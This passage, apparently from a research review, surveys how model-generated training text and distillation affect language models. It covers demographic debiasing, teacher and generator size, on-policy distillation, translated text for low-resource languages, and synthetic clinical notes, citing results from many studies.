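The stereotype score below is the percentage of cases in which the student model preferred a stereotyped association to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

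| Training | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Swapped words | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Swapped, rewritten and filtered | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Plain swapping reduced bias but damaged the students' language, and rewriting repaired most of the damage. The reduction in bias was modest, especially for BERT. Some of the change may come from the extra training, because Parihar and colleagues did not fine-tune a student on the unswapped commentary. On practical tasks, such as recognising men's and women's professions, rewriting was usually no better than plain swapping.

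Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, found a different trade-off with a classifier of short, simple sentences. The classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 points between the genders. Plain gender swapping reduced the gap to 0.7 points but lowered overall accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%. Swapping with a language model's paraphrases reduced the gap only to 1.9 points but raised overall accuracy to 99.1%. The sentences were so easy to classify that the result is weak evidence about realistic text.

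*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found no significant change in fairness by age, gender or ethnicity when models trained on notes that had been rephrased, but not demographically balanced, instead of the originals. *FairEnc* (2026) trained a glaucoma detector on eye images and generated notes, some with no demographic details and some with random ones. Using each kind of note as the main text half the time gave the best compromise between accuracy and fairness.

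None of these studies compared language models trained on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same generated collection. The closest experiment used chest scans rather than text. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) pretrained one classifier on generated scans with equal numbers from each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, and another on generated scans that matched the real, unequal shares. They then fine-tuned both on real scans. The classifier pretrained on balanced scans scored about 0.12 higher on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

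The balanced version, fine-tuned on only 1% of the real scans, scored 0.52 on its worst group, compared with 0.17 for a classifier trained on all the real scans and no generated ones. This comparison is less trustworthy because the generator was trained on scans from the same pool as the test set, which may have given an advantage to any classifier pretrained on its images.

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) pretrained classifiers on 565,000 generated chest X-rays that were much better balanced by sex and ethnicity than the real ones. After fine-tuning on real X-rays, the gap between groups in missed diagnoses was 19.3% smaller. They did not try pretraining on an equally large unbalanced set, so the improvement may come partly from having more images.

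In both studies, pretraining on generated images and then fine-tuning on real ones worked better than mixing the two. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, adding 40,000 balanced generated scans to 500 real ones made the classifier worse. It is unknown whether training order matters as much for text.

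## When a larger teacher helps a smaller student

Larger models usually have more knowledge and make fewer mistakes, but they cost more to run, and a small student can't always acquire that knowledge. For rewriting web pages, a generator with one to eight billion parameters has usually worked about as well as a larger one. A larger generator can help more with hard problems, because the generator has to solve them before a student can learn from the solutions.

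### A scaling law for distillation

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a teacher's ability affects its student. It covers students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The results show how a teacher can be too weak or too strong for its student. But the students learned from the teachers' probabilities on human-written web pages, not from generated text, so the results don't show how large a generator should be.

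| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N_S$ | The student's number of parameters |
| $D_S$ | The number of tokens the student trains on |
| $L_T$ | The teacher's loss on human text |
| $L_S$ | The student's loss on human text after distillation |
| $\tilde L_S$ | The loss the same student would reach on as many tokens without a teacher |

The law predicts the student's loss as

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

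The other letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments. The law matched the observed losses to within about 1%.

In the formula, the teacher's size and training length matter only through its loss, $L_T$, so a small teacher trained for a long time should be as useful as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal. Everything after $L_T$ describes how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens.

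The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. For a strong teacher, the middle bracket is close to 1, so the law for a given student has the form $L_T+K/L_T^{c_0}$, where $K$ is a constant. With invented values of $K=13$ and $c_0=3$, a teacher with a loss of 3.0 produces a student with a loss of 3.48. Lowering the teacher's loss to 2.5 lowers the student's to 3.33, but lowering the teacher's further, to 2.0, raises the student's to 3.63. Researchers call this worsening the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed it in their experiments, where the difference between the two models' probabilities kept growing as the teacher improved.

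A weak teacher causes a different problem. As the student gets larger and trains for longer, its predicted loss approaches the teacher's but never falls below it, so a student that could reach a loss of 2.5 by itself has nothing to gain from a teacher with a loss of 2.8. In practice, Busbridge and colleagues saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula doesn't allow because it always adds a positive term to $L_T$.

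They also compared distillation with ordinary training on the same human text:

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A good teacher exists, and the student has limited text or computing power | Distillation |
| The student has ample text or computing power | Ordinary training |
| The developer would have to train a teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |
| The teacher will train many students, or has other uses | Distillation, up to a limit that rises with the student's size |

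Even an existing teacher adds compute, because it has to process every token the student trains on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two. A 1-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token for itself and 14 billion for the teacher. Without the teacher, the student could train on more than three times as many tokens with the same compute. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

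### Longer training can make a worse teacher

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested 24 teachers on one student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. The student learned from a weighted sum of the text loss and the probability loss. The table shows the average relative improvement in accuracy on 15 tests, compared with the same student without a teacher:

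| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The largest teacher was the best after 30 billion tokens of training, but after 300 billion it was worse than a teacher the same size as the student, even though it predicted text far better. The differences are small. The student scored about 40% without a teacher, so a relative gain of 4.3% is less than two percentage points. But extending the 8-billion-parameter teacher's training from 100 to 300 billion tokens also reduced the student's gains in predicting text, on educational web pages and on other kinds of writing.

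The results partly support the idea that only the teacher's loss matters. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion had almost the same perplexity (10.2 and 10.0), and they improved the student's predictions of educational web pages by almost the same amount (3.3% and 3.2%). On other kinds of text, however, the smaller teacher's student improved by 7.6% and the larger teacher's by 5.4%. A law fitted to one kind of text may therefore miss differences on others.

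Even a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens seemed to help with the tests, although it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Lu and Liu tried six weightings of the two losses for each teacher and reported the best one for each kind of measure, which tends to exaggerate small gains.

### How large should a generator be?

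When the teacher supplies text, developers can compare sizes directly by having several generators rewrite the same pages. Niklaus and colleagues did this with five sizes of Gemma 3 and their mathematics prompt, then trained students of four sizes on equal parts rewritten and original text:

| Generator | 0.5B student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
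| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

Every student improved when the generator grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters. With larger generators, the scores showed no clear trend. The largest student scored 0.21 points higher with the 12-billion-parameter generator than with the 1-billion-parameter one, which is within the variation Niklaus and colleagues saw between random seeds. That student also learned as much from a generator one-sixth its size as from one four times its size. Using the 12- or 27-billion-parameter generator took five to ten times as much GPU time.

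A model with fewer than one billion parameters is sometimes large enough to write the training text. With the tutorial prompt, text from the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 gave a score of 14.45, slightly above the 14.30 from Gemma 3 1B. SmolLM2's fine-tuning had included rewriting, which may have made up for its size. Its 135-million-parameter version was clearly too small, at 12.69, and its 1.7-billion-parameter version did best, at 15.88.

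*BeyondWeb* found that the gains levelled off at a somewhat larger teacher size. Its 1-billion-parameter students reached 47.3% accuracy with rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 48.8% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 49.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Repeating the original web text instead gave 45.5%.

Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator consistently beat a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one gave no further improvement. The largest generator produced worse students than the 8-billion-parameter one when the text was pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, and about equal students when it was questions and answers. These students trained on only 5 billion tokens, at most a fifth of them generated, so the experiment might have missed benefits that appear in longer training.

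The three studies place the limit at about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used different prompts and measures, and each tried only a few sizes; Kang and colleagues, for example, tested nothing between 8 and 70 billion. But none found a reliable benefit from a generator larger than 8 billion.

A generator's own test scores are no better a guide than its size. *BeyondWeb* had four models rewrite pages with the same prompt:

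| Generator | Its own average score | Its student's score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

The generator with the lowest score produced the best student. The students differ by only one point, so the ranking may not be reliable, but the scores give no reason to prefer the strongest generator.

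### Why rewriting needs so little knowledge

If a web page gives the year a bridge opened, a generator can turn that fact into a question and answer even if its training data never mentioned the bridge. When it writes from a prompt without a source page, the year has to come from what it learned in training, and if the year is wrong, the student learns the mistake.

Generator size begins to matter when the prompt demands more than a change of format. When Niklaus and colleagues used the REWIRE prompt, which asks for a plan before the new version, their student scored 13.29 with a 270-million-parameter generator, 13.72 with a 1-billion-parameter one and 14.58 with a 4-billion-parameter one. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues, who designed REWIRE, believed that rewriting required a large model. Even so, the simpler table and mathematics prompts gave higher scores with the 1-billion-parameter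 generator than REWIRE did with the 4-billion-parameter one.

None of these three studies compared generator sizes for text written from a prompt, so the case for using larger generators for such text rests more on reasoning than on measurement. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) provides some evidence from fine-tuning. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on 1,400 generated examples. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the overlap between the student's answers and reference answers by 6.6%, far more than any filtering method did. But the student's faithfulness score fell very slightly, so the larger generator improved the wording more than the accuracy.

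A strong teacher is probably most useful for expert knowledge. To choose a teacher for its small medical models, *MedPsy* (2026) compared three candidates on medical tests. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, averaged 74.8%, about two points more than the other two, and its lead was greatest on the most specialised questions. *MedPsy* then compared students trained on the teachers' answers, and the results supported the choice. Some students overtake their teachers, so the paper's claim that a teacher's ability sets a ceiling for its student is too strong as a general rule. But a small model is unlikely to work out by itself a drug interaction that neither its teacher nor its other training text mentions.

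### Copying the style without the ability

Some early attempts to copy strong chatbots seemed more successful than they were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without becoming as accurate. A fluent, well-organised answer to a medical question looks much the same whether or not the dose is right, so a reader who doesn't check the facts may overrate the student.

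A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Xu and colleagues (2024) reported this for fine-tuning on instructions and answers in *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on equal amounts of text from several generators. The student gained most from its own text. Text from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family came second, ahead of text from the more capable but differently trained Qwen3-8B. The advantage of the Qwen text depended on the student, because a Llama student showed the opposite pattern.

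In that experiment, the average probability a student gave to a text didn't predict how useful the text would be. This contradicts the familiar explanation that a model's own text helps it, despite containing nothing new to the model, because students learn best from text they already find likely. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), however, reports success in choosing teachers for reasoning by a similar measure, the student's loss on only the first tokens of each teacher's answers. Both results may be right, because the opening of an answer could reveal a mismatch that disappears in an average over the whole text. For now, a developer would do better to train small students on samples from each candidate teacher than to rely on any one score.

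Cost can also favour a weaker generator. Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared generators of reasoning problems' solutions at equal cost, and the cheaper generators won. A generator with a third of the parameters can write about three solutions for the price of one. Suppose a large generator solves a certain problem in 50% of its attempts and a small one in 30%. One attempt by the large generator gives a correct solution half the time, but three attempts by the small one give at least one correct solution 66% of the time:

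$$1-(1-0.3)^3\approx 0.66$$

If the problem is so hard that the large generator solves it in 10% of its attempts and the small one in 1%, the small one has only about a 3% chance of solving it in its three attempts. The extra attempts are also much less useful if nobody can tell which solutions are right.

### Learning to reason from long answers

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and a student can train on those steps as ordinary text. Small students often learn poorly from them, a problem Van Duijn and colleagues call the small model learnability gap. As an example, they cite *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, in which Li and colleagues (2025) found that small students didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning and did better after training on shorter reasoning from smaller teachers.

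One likely cause is that mistakes accumulate. During training, the student reads the teacher's steps, which are mostly correct. When it later solves a problem, each step builds on its own earlier steps, including any wrong ones. If a student makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and can never correct one, it finishes a 20-step solution correctly 82% of the time, but a 200-step solution only 13% of the time. Real models can sometimes correct an error, so the calculation is too pessimistic, but small models are probably worse at this too.

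The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models show that training on long reasoning can work very well for somewhat larger students. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate training examples for smaller models. After training on 800,000 of these examples, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, according to figures collected in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). A newer 8-billion-parameter student, trained on a later version of R1, scored 86%. Every answer in this competition is a whole number, so a student that had copied only R1's style couldn't have scored so well.

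These results are compatible with those of Gudibande and colleagues. A chatbot's short answer gives its conclusion, but R1's text also includes the steps leading to it, which a student can reuse on new problems. DeepSeek's students also started from newer and better base models. In 2026, observers still disagreed about how much distillation from American models had contributed to the progress of Chinese ones.

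Researchers have tried several ways to address the mismatch between strong teachers and small students. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes earlier work that used a medium-sized "teacher assistant", which learns from the large model and then teaches the small one. Its own approach gives the student more computation without adding parameters. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) instead trains the teacher to suit the student, partly by penalising wordy reasoning while trying to keep the essential steps.

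### On-policy distillation

Another solution is to let the student write and use the teacher only to mark its work. In on-policy distillation, training repeats these steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token.
3. A program compares this with the student's own probability for the same token.
4. Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one.

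The loss is the reverse of the divergence used in ordinary distillation, with the student's text in place of the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

In the earlier example about a morning drink, the teacher gave "petrol" a probability of $q=0.01$ and Student B gave it $p_\theta=0.39$. Student B therefore writes "petrol" in about two of every five attempts and gets a penalty of $\log(0.39/0.01)\approx 3.66$ each time. If the teacher wrote the text, "petrol" would come up only once in a hundred attempts, and the student would get no feedback from the teacher on its most common mistake.

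Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, compares the method to a chess coach who grades each of a player's own moves. A beginner who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions the beginner rarely reaches. Playing without a coach gives relevant practice, but the only feedback is the result of the game, as in reinforcement learning where the student learns only whether its final answer was right.

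In one of the company's examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and failed to account for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from the text before it. The student could therefore learn where its reasoning had gone wrong.

The reported savings are large. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these figures from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open models:

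| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a higher score in a tenth of the computing time. But it needs a teacher that can already solve the problems, and the figures don't include the computing time needed to train one.

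Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 examples of a teacher's reasoning, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimates that reaching the same score by further training on a teacher's text would have needed 9 times as much compute if the text already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate it first.

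Those ratios rely on an extrapolation from the earlier part of the training, because nobody ran the alternative that needs more compute. They also leave out the first 400,000 examples, which both methods need. With these included, the company's figures imply that the alternative would take about 3.4 times as much compute as on-policy distillation with existing text, and 4.4 times as much with new text. That is still a substantial saving, though the experiment also served to demonstrate Tinker, the company's own training service.

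### Does on-policy distillation need a large teacher?

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, paired five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as teacher and student in all 25 combinations. The teachers had learned school and competition mathematics by reinforcement learning. The smallest student's highest accuracy fell from 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher to 39.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one and 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The largest student did better with each larger teacher, from 77.7% with the smallest to 87.3% with the largest. In general, larger teachers helped until they were about the student's size.

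Every student larger than its teacher outperformed it. The teachers had learned useful habits for mathematics, which the students could combine with their own greater knowledge. A developer could therefore run expensive reinforcement learning on a small model, then train larger models on its output.

Bao and colleagues also fitted a law for the students' errors. For teachers no larger than the student, it implies that if two teachers are equally accurate but one is twice the size of the other, the larger teacher's student makes about 21% more errors. This part of the law is less certain because larger teachers were almost always more accurate in the 25 main runs, and the researchers had to add five runs with other teachers to separate size from accuracy. They also ran each combination only once.

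Other results also suggest that a larger teacher isn't always better. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student did about as well on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter teacher as with a 14-billion-parameter one. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from a version of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning, but gained little from a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. But similarity isn't enough by itself. The same paper cites a case where the teacher whose probabilities were closest to the student's wasn't the best one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* suggests this is because the teacher must both reason in a way that is compatible with the student's and be able to do something the student hasn't already learned.

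Thinking Machines Lab calls the loss "unhackable" because a student can lower it only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, whenever a student's accuracy declined late in training, its score from the teacher kept rising. A developer should therefore test the student on separate problems during training and stop when its accuracy falls, even if the loss is still decreasing.

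The choice between the two methods also depends on what else the student has to do. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter expert teachers. On one set of agent tasks, fine-tuning on the teachers' text recovered 99.3% of their performance, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But fine-tuning lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. With teachers the same size as the student, the two methods recovered nearly the same share of the teachers' performance, and fine-tuning lowered the unrelated scores much less.

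On-policy distillation may mainly make a student more reliable at what it can already do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured the share of problems each student could solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. After distillation, the student's success rate in a single attempt was higher, but it stayed below that share in all 27 combinations of method, student size and test. The smallest students also stayed furthest behind their teachers. On AIME 2026, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that reasoned before answering had at most a tenth of the teacher's success rate.

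When a student model trains on its own answers, the teacher can't reward a correct step that the student never writes, so new knowledge has to come from another source. The Qwen3 team first trained its smaller models on larger models' answers, then on the smaller models' own answers with feedback from the larger ones.

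## Filling gaps where human text is scarce

A teacher model can pass on only what it has learned, and some subjects have little public text to learn from. Most languages are almost absent from the web, hospitals can't publish their patients' records, and a corpus as small as a child's experience of language contains few examples of any rare construction. Generated text is attractive in these cases because there may be almost no alternative, but it is hard to judge because there is little human text to compare it with.

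### Languages with little written text

The simplest way to get more text in a language is to translate it from English, which is a kind of rewriting.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested this with Indonesian and Tamil. They trained GPT-2 models on native text (text that people wrote in the language), on translated English, or on translated English followed by native text. The native-only models had 4.3 billion tokens of Indonesian or 5 billion of Tamil, while the models trained on both kinds of text had only 1 billion and 2.5 billion native tokens.

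The table shows the accuracy of the largest students, which have 774 million parameters, on tests in the native language. In the inference test, the student decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Pretraining text | Indonesian sentiment | Indonesian inference | Indonesian toxicity | Tamil sentiment | Tamil inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 | 75.8 | 40.0 |
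| Native | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 43.4 |
| Translated | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 90.6 | 43.6 |
| Translated, then native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 92.1 | 45.6 |

Training on translated text worked about as well as training on native text for sentiment and inference, and sometimes better. It worked much worse for recognising toxic comments, presumably because text translated from English lacks the insults Indonesians use. Adding a billion native tokens closed only a third of that gap. The Indonesian student trained only on translations also did no better than guessing at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

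The comparison somewhat favours translation, because Velasco and Roque fine-tuned every student on task examples also translated from English, and half of their English source text came from pages selected for educational value. Still, the translations didn't have to be good to be useful. Tamil students gained at least as much as Indonesian ones, even though the Tamil translation model scored 4.6 out of 100 for overlap with reference translations and the Indonesian model scored 38.7. Overlap scores tend to be unfairly low for languages with long, inflected words, so they probably understate the quality of the Tamil.

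Velasco and Roque also had Llama 3.1 8B simplify the English before translation, reasoning that simple sentences are easier to translate. This reduced the number of distinct words in the English text from 12.7 million to 9.6 million, and the students became worse at predicting native text. Their scores on the other tests changed little.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translates a sample of Nemotron-CC into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. Students trained on this text needed about 28 billion tokens to match the final score of students trained on HPLT 2.0, a multilingual web collection, and then kept improving. But native text worked better for Norwegian idioms and local knowledge. Benchmarks adapted from English sometimes favoured the translated text, so a developer using only those could miss this weakness. *TransBERT* (2026) describes a similar result from 2023, in which Basque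 text translated from Spanish was no better than native text when used alone but helped when researchers added it to native text.

A generator can also write in the language directly. For *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), open models wrote most of a 540-billion-token collection in ten Indian languages, usually by turning web pages into textbook passages, stories and other formats. To simulate scarcity, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text, then continued training either with three more passes over the same text or with generated text.

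They conclude that generated text can substitute for web text when it is limited, since the two students' scores differed by less than a point on all six tests. But the scores are close to what guessing would give. On a two-way sentiment test, for example, the students scored 49.1% and 49.9%. Neither student had learned enough for the tests to show which text was better.

In their other, more informative experiment, they took a Llama model that had finished pretraining and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages. With generated text in place of web text, the model did slightly better on sentiment (63.1% against 61.7%) but worse at recognising paraphrases (73.6% against 78.2%) and at inference (40.3% against 43.3%).

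Generated text can have an advantage over translation when the subject is local. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) studies Javanese and Sundanese, which have over 80 million and 32 million speakers but little text online. Six models wrote short stories about topics such as weddings, food and farming, each with a correct and an incorrect final sentence. A student model then learned to pick the correct one.

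Training on 2,000 stories by GPT-4o gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for 2,000 stories translated from Indonesian. Training on stories by Mixtral-8x7B, the model that wrote Cosmopedia, gave 54.9%, little better than guessing. Native speakers checked a sample of Mixtral's stories in both languages and judged none of them correct.

Native speakers found 96% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories culturally relevant, the same share as for human-written stories. They found only 14% of translated stories relevant, even after a person had corrected the translations. However, only 80% of GPT-4o's stories were correct. Its advantage in generating training stories may also come partly from the choice of topics, because the people who wrote test stories used the same topic list as the models. On test stories translated from Indonesian, student models trained on translations did as well as the other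 students or better.

### Why generators are weakest where their text is most needed

A generator learns a language from human text, so it writes worse in languages with less of that text, which are also the languages where developers most need its output.

Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, measured this with three commercial models and six Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers rated the fluency of the texts from 1 to 5. In one version, the prompt gave only a topic. In another, it also contained 300 words from a dictionary and three examples that a native speaker had written. The fluency columns are for five-word sentences:

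| Language | Dictionary entries | Fluency, topic only | Words not in the dictionary, topic only | Fluency with words and examples | Error of an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71,017 | 4.99 | 3% | 4.97 | −0.04 |
| Vietnamese | 33,968 | 4.67 | 2% | 4.54 | +0.40 |
| Javanese | 65,568 | 3.96 | 25% | 3.74 | +0.44 |
| Minangkabau | 33,149 | 3.50 | 37% | 4.32 | +0.60 |
| Acehnese | 10,638 | 3.07 | 41% | 4.34 | +0.58 |
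| Hitu | 1,347 | 1.79 | 84% | 3.39 | +1.19 |

The 84% figure for Hitu is probably too high, because real Hitu words missing from the small dictionary count as errors. But the speakers rated the text 1.79, which confirms that it was very poor.

The dictionary words and examples helped most for the languages in which the models were weakest. They made the Vietnamese and Javanese texts less fluent, apparently because the Vietnamese dictionary contained valid but rarely used words and the Javanese one represented a different variety from the one the annotator spoke. Dictionaries and word lists exist for about 70% of the world's languages, whereas Wikipedia and Common Crawl have text in only about 4%, so the method could reach many more languages. Sinanta and colleagues did not train a model on the texts, so nobody knows how much a student model would learn from them.

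The last column shows that automatic checking fails for the same languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Indonesian texts almost exactly as native speakers did, but rated Hitu texts 1.19 points higher than they did. Its ranking of the Hitu texts also barely agreed with theirs (a correlation of 0.15). A filter built on such a model would be least reliable for the languages with the most bad text to remove.

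Generators also write in neighbouring languages instead of the one requested. In the work on Indian languages, a model prompted to write in Gujarati wrote in Telugu because a news article mentioned the government of Telangana, a Telugu-speaking state.

Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* (November 2026) describes a similar problem, in which the Qwen model answered in Thai when asked for Lao. After distillation from the Kimi model, it reached 93% of its teacher's score for translation into Lao and could still use Thai. Together AI sells model training, so it is reporting on its own product. If the report is right, a student can learn a language it lacks from a larger model that can use it. But a score relative to the teacher's doesn't show how good the teacher's Lao is, and for a language like Hitu there may be no competent teacher.

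Poor text can still be better than none. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) trained translation systems on generated sentence pairs and found the largest gains for the languages whose generated text was noisiest. For Macedonian and Ukrainian, which already had cleaner text, the extra data made one existing system worse. Whether generated text is worth using therefore depends on how much better it is than what the student would otherwise learn from, not on its quality alone.

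### Clinical records

Hospitals hold a lot of text, but privacy rules keep most researchers away from it. Removing names and addresses isn't enough to make it anonymous, because the story itself can identify someone. *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that mental health notes are especially risky because they describe trauma, family relationships and dangers to the patient in combinations that may fit only one person.

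The same rules probably keep real notes out of the generators' training data, so a model asked to write a psychiatric referral has to piece one together from textbooks, research papers and other public writing.

Sharoff and colleagues created 12,960 patient stories by combining two ages, two genders, three descriptions each of sexuality and ethnicity, six diagnoses, and three descriptions of medication, five of risk and four of past treatment. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B each wrote four documents per story: an initial assessment, a letter, a referral and a care plan. The researchers analysed the grammar of 192 of these documents, and one researcher, a professor of mental health nursing, judged how well they matched clinical practice.

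The documents had suitable structures and terminology, and most of the patients were believable. The grammar varied with the type of document, as it should. In care plans, 83% to 89% of the clauses described actions, compared with 61% to 67% in the others. But there were many faults that a reader outside the profession could miss:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong kind of writing | A referral between specialists explains what a common antidepressant is |
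| Wrong country | Notes for the British health service reflect American treatment habits |
| Wrong treatment | Doses are at or above the top of the recommended range |
| Missing detail | A patient takes "antipsychotics", with no drug named |

Llama also mentioned marijuana 25 times in the stories of White British patients and 1,189 times in those of Afro-Caribbean patients, though the stories were otherwise identical. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean stories, so the rate per story was about 24 times as high, compared with about 1.5 times as high for Mistral. Counting the patients of each ethnicity would not have revealed this difference, because the researchers had fixed every patient's ethnicity.

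Both generators are small, so stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes. Sharoff and colleagues also had no matching set of real notes and did not train a model on the generated ones.

In an early experiment in 2023, Kweon and colleagues trained a clinical model, Asclepius, on notes generated from published case reports. When tested on real notes, it did about as well as a version trained on real notes. Most of the tasks, such as summarising a note or answering questions about it, gave the model the note to work from. A model can learn to do such tasks even if the notes it was trained on contain wrong doses.

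Tasks that depend on small details are harder. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* examined about a million rewritten hospital notes. The rewritten notes worked well for broad predictions but had lost details needed for assigning ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses. Rewriting each note in pieces preserved more detail but introduced more false statements, because the generator couldn't see the rest of the note. Even so, adding rewritten notes to the training data helped models assign rare codes. Rewriting real notes solves only part of the privacy problem, because the generator must still be given the originals and a patient's story may still be recognisable in the new version.

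Generated notes also tend to lack the varied synonyms, abbreviations and negations of real ones, according to *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). A doctor might write "pt denies SOB" for a patient who reports no shortness of breath, and a student model trained only on full sentences could misinterpret it. The paper addresses this by including a small, varied selection of real notes in the prompts, which again requires access to real notes.

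*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, argues that generated notes are more than a fallback for when privacy rules out real ones, because developers can control what the generated notes contain. The gains on rare codes support this, but specifying the diagnosis in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the treatment in the note is right.

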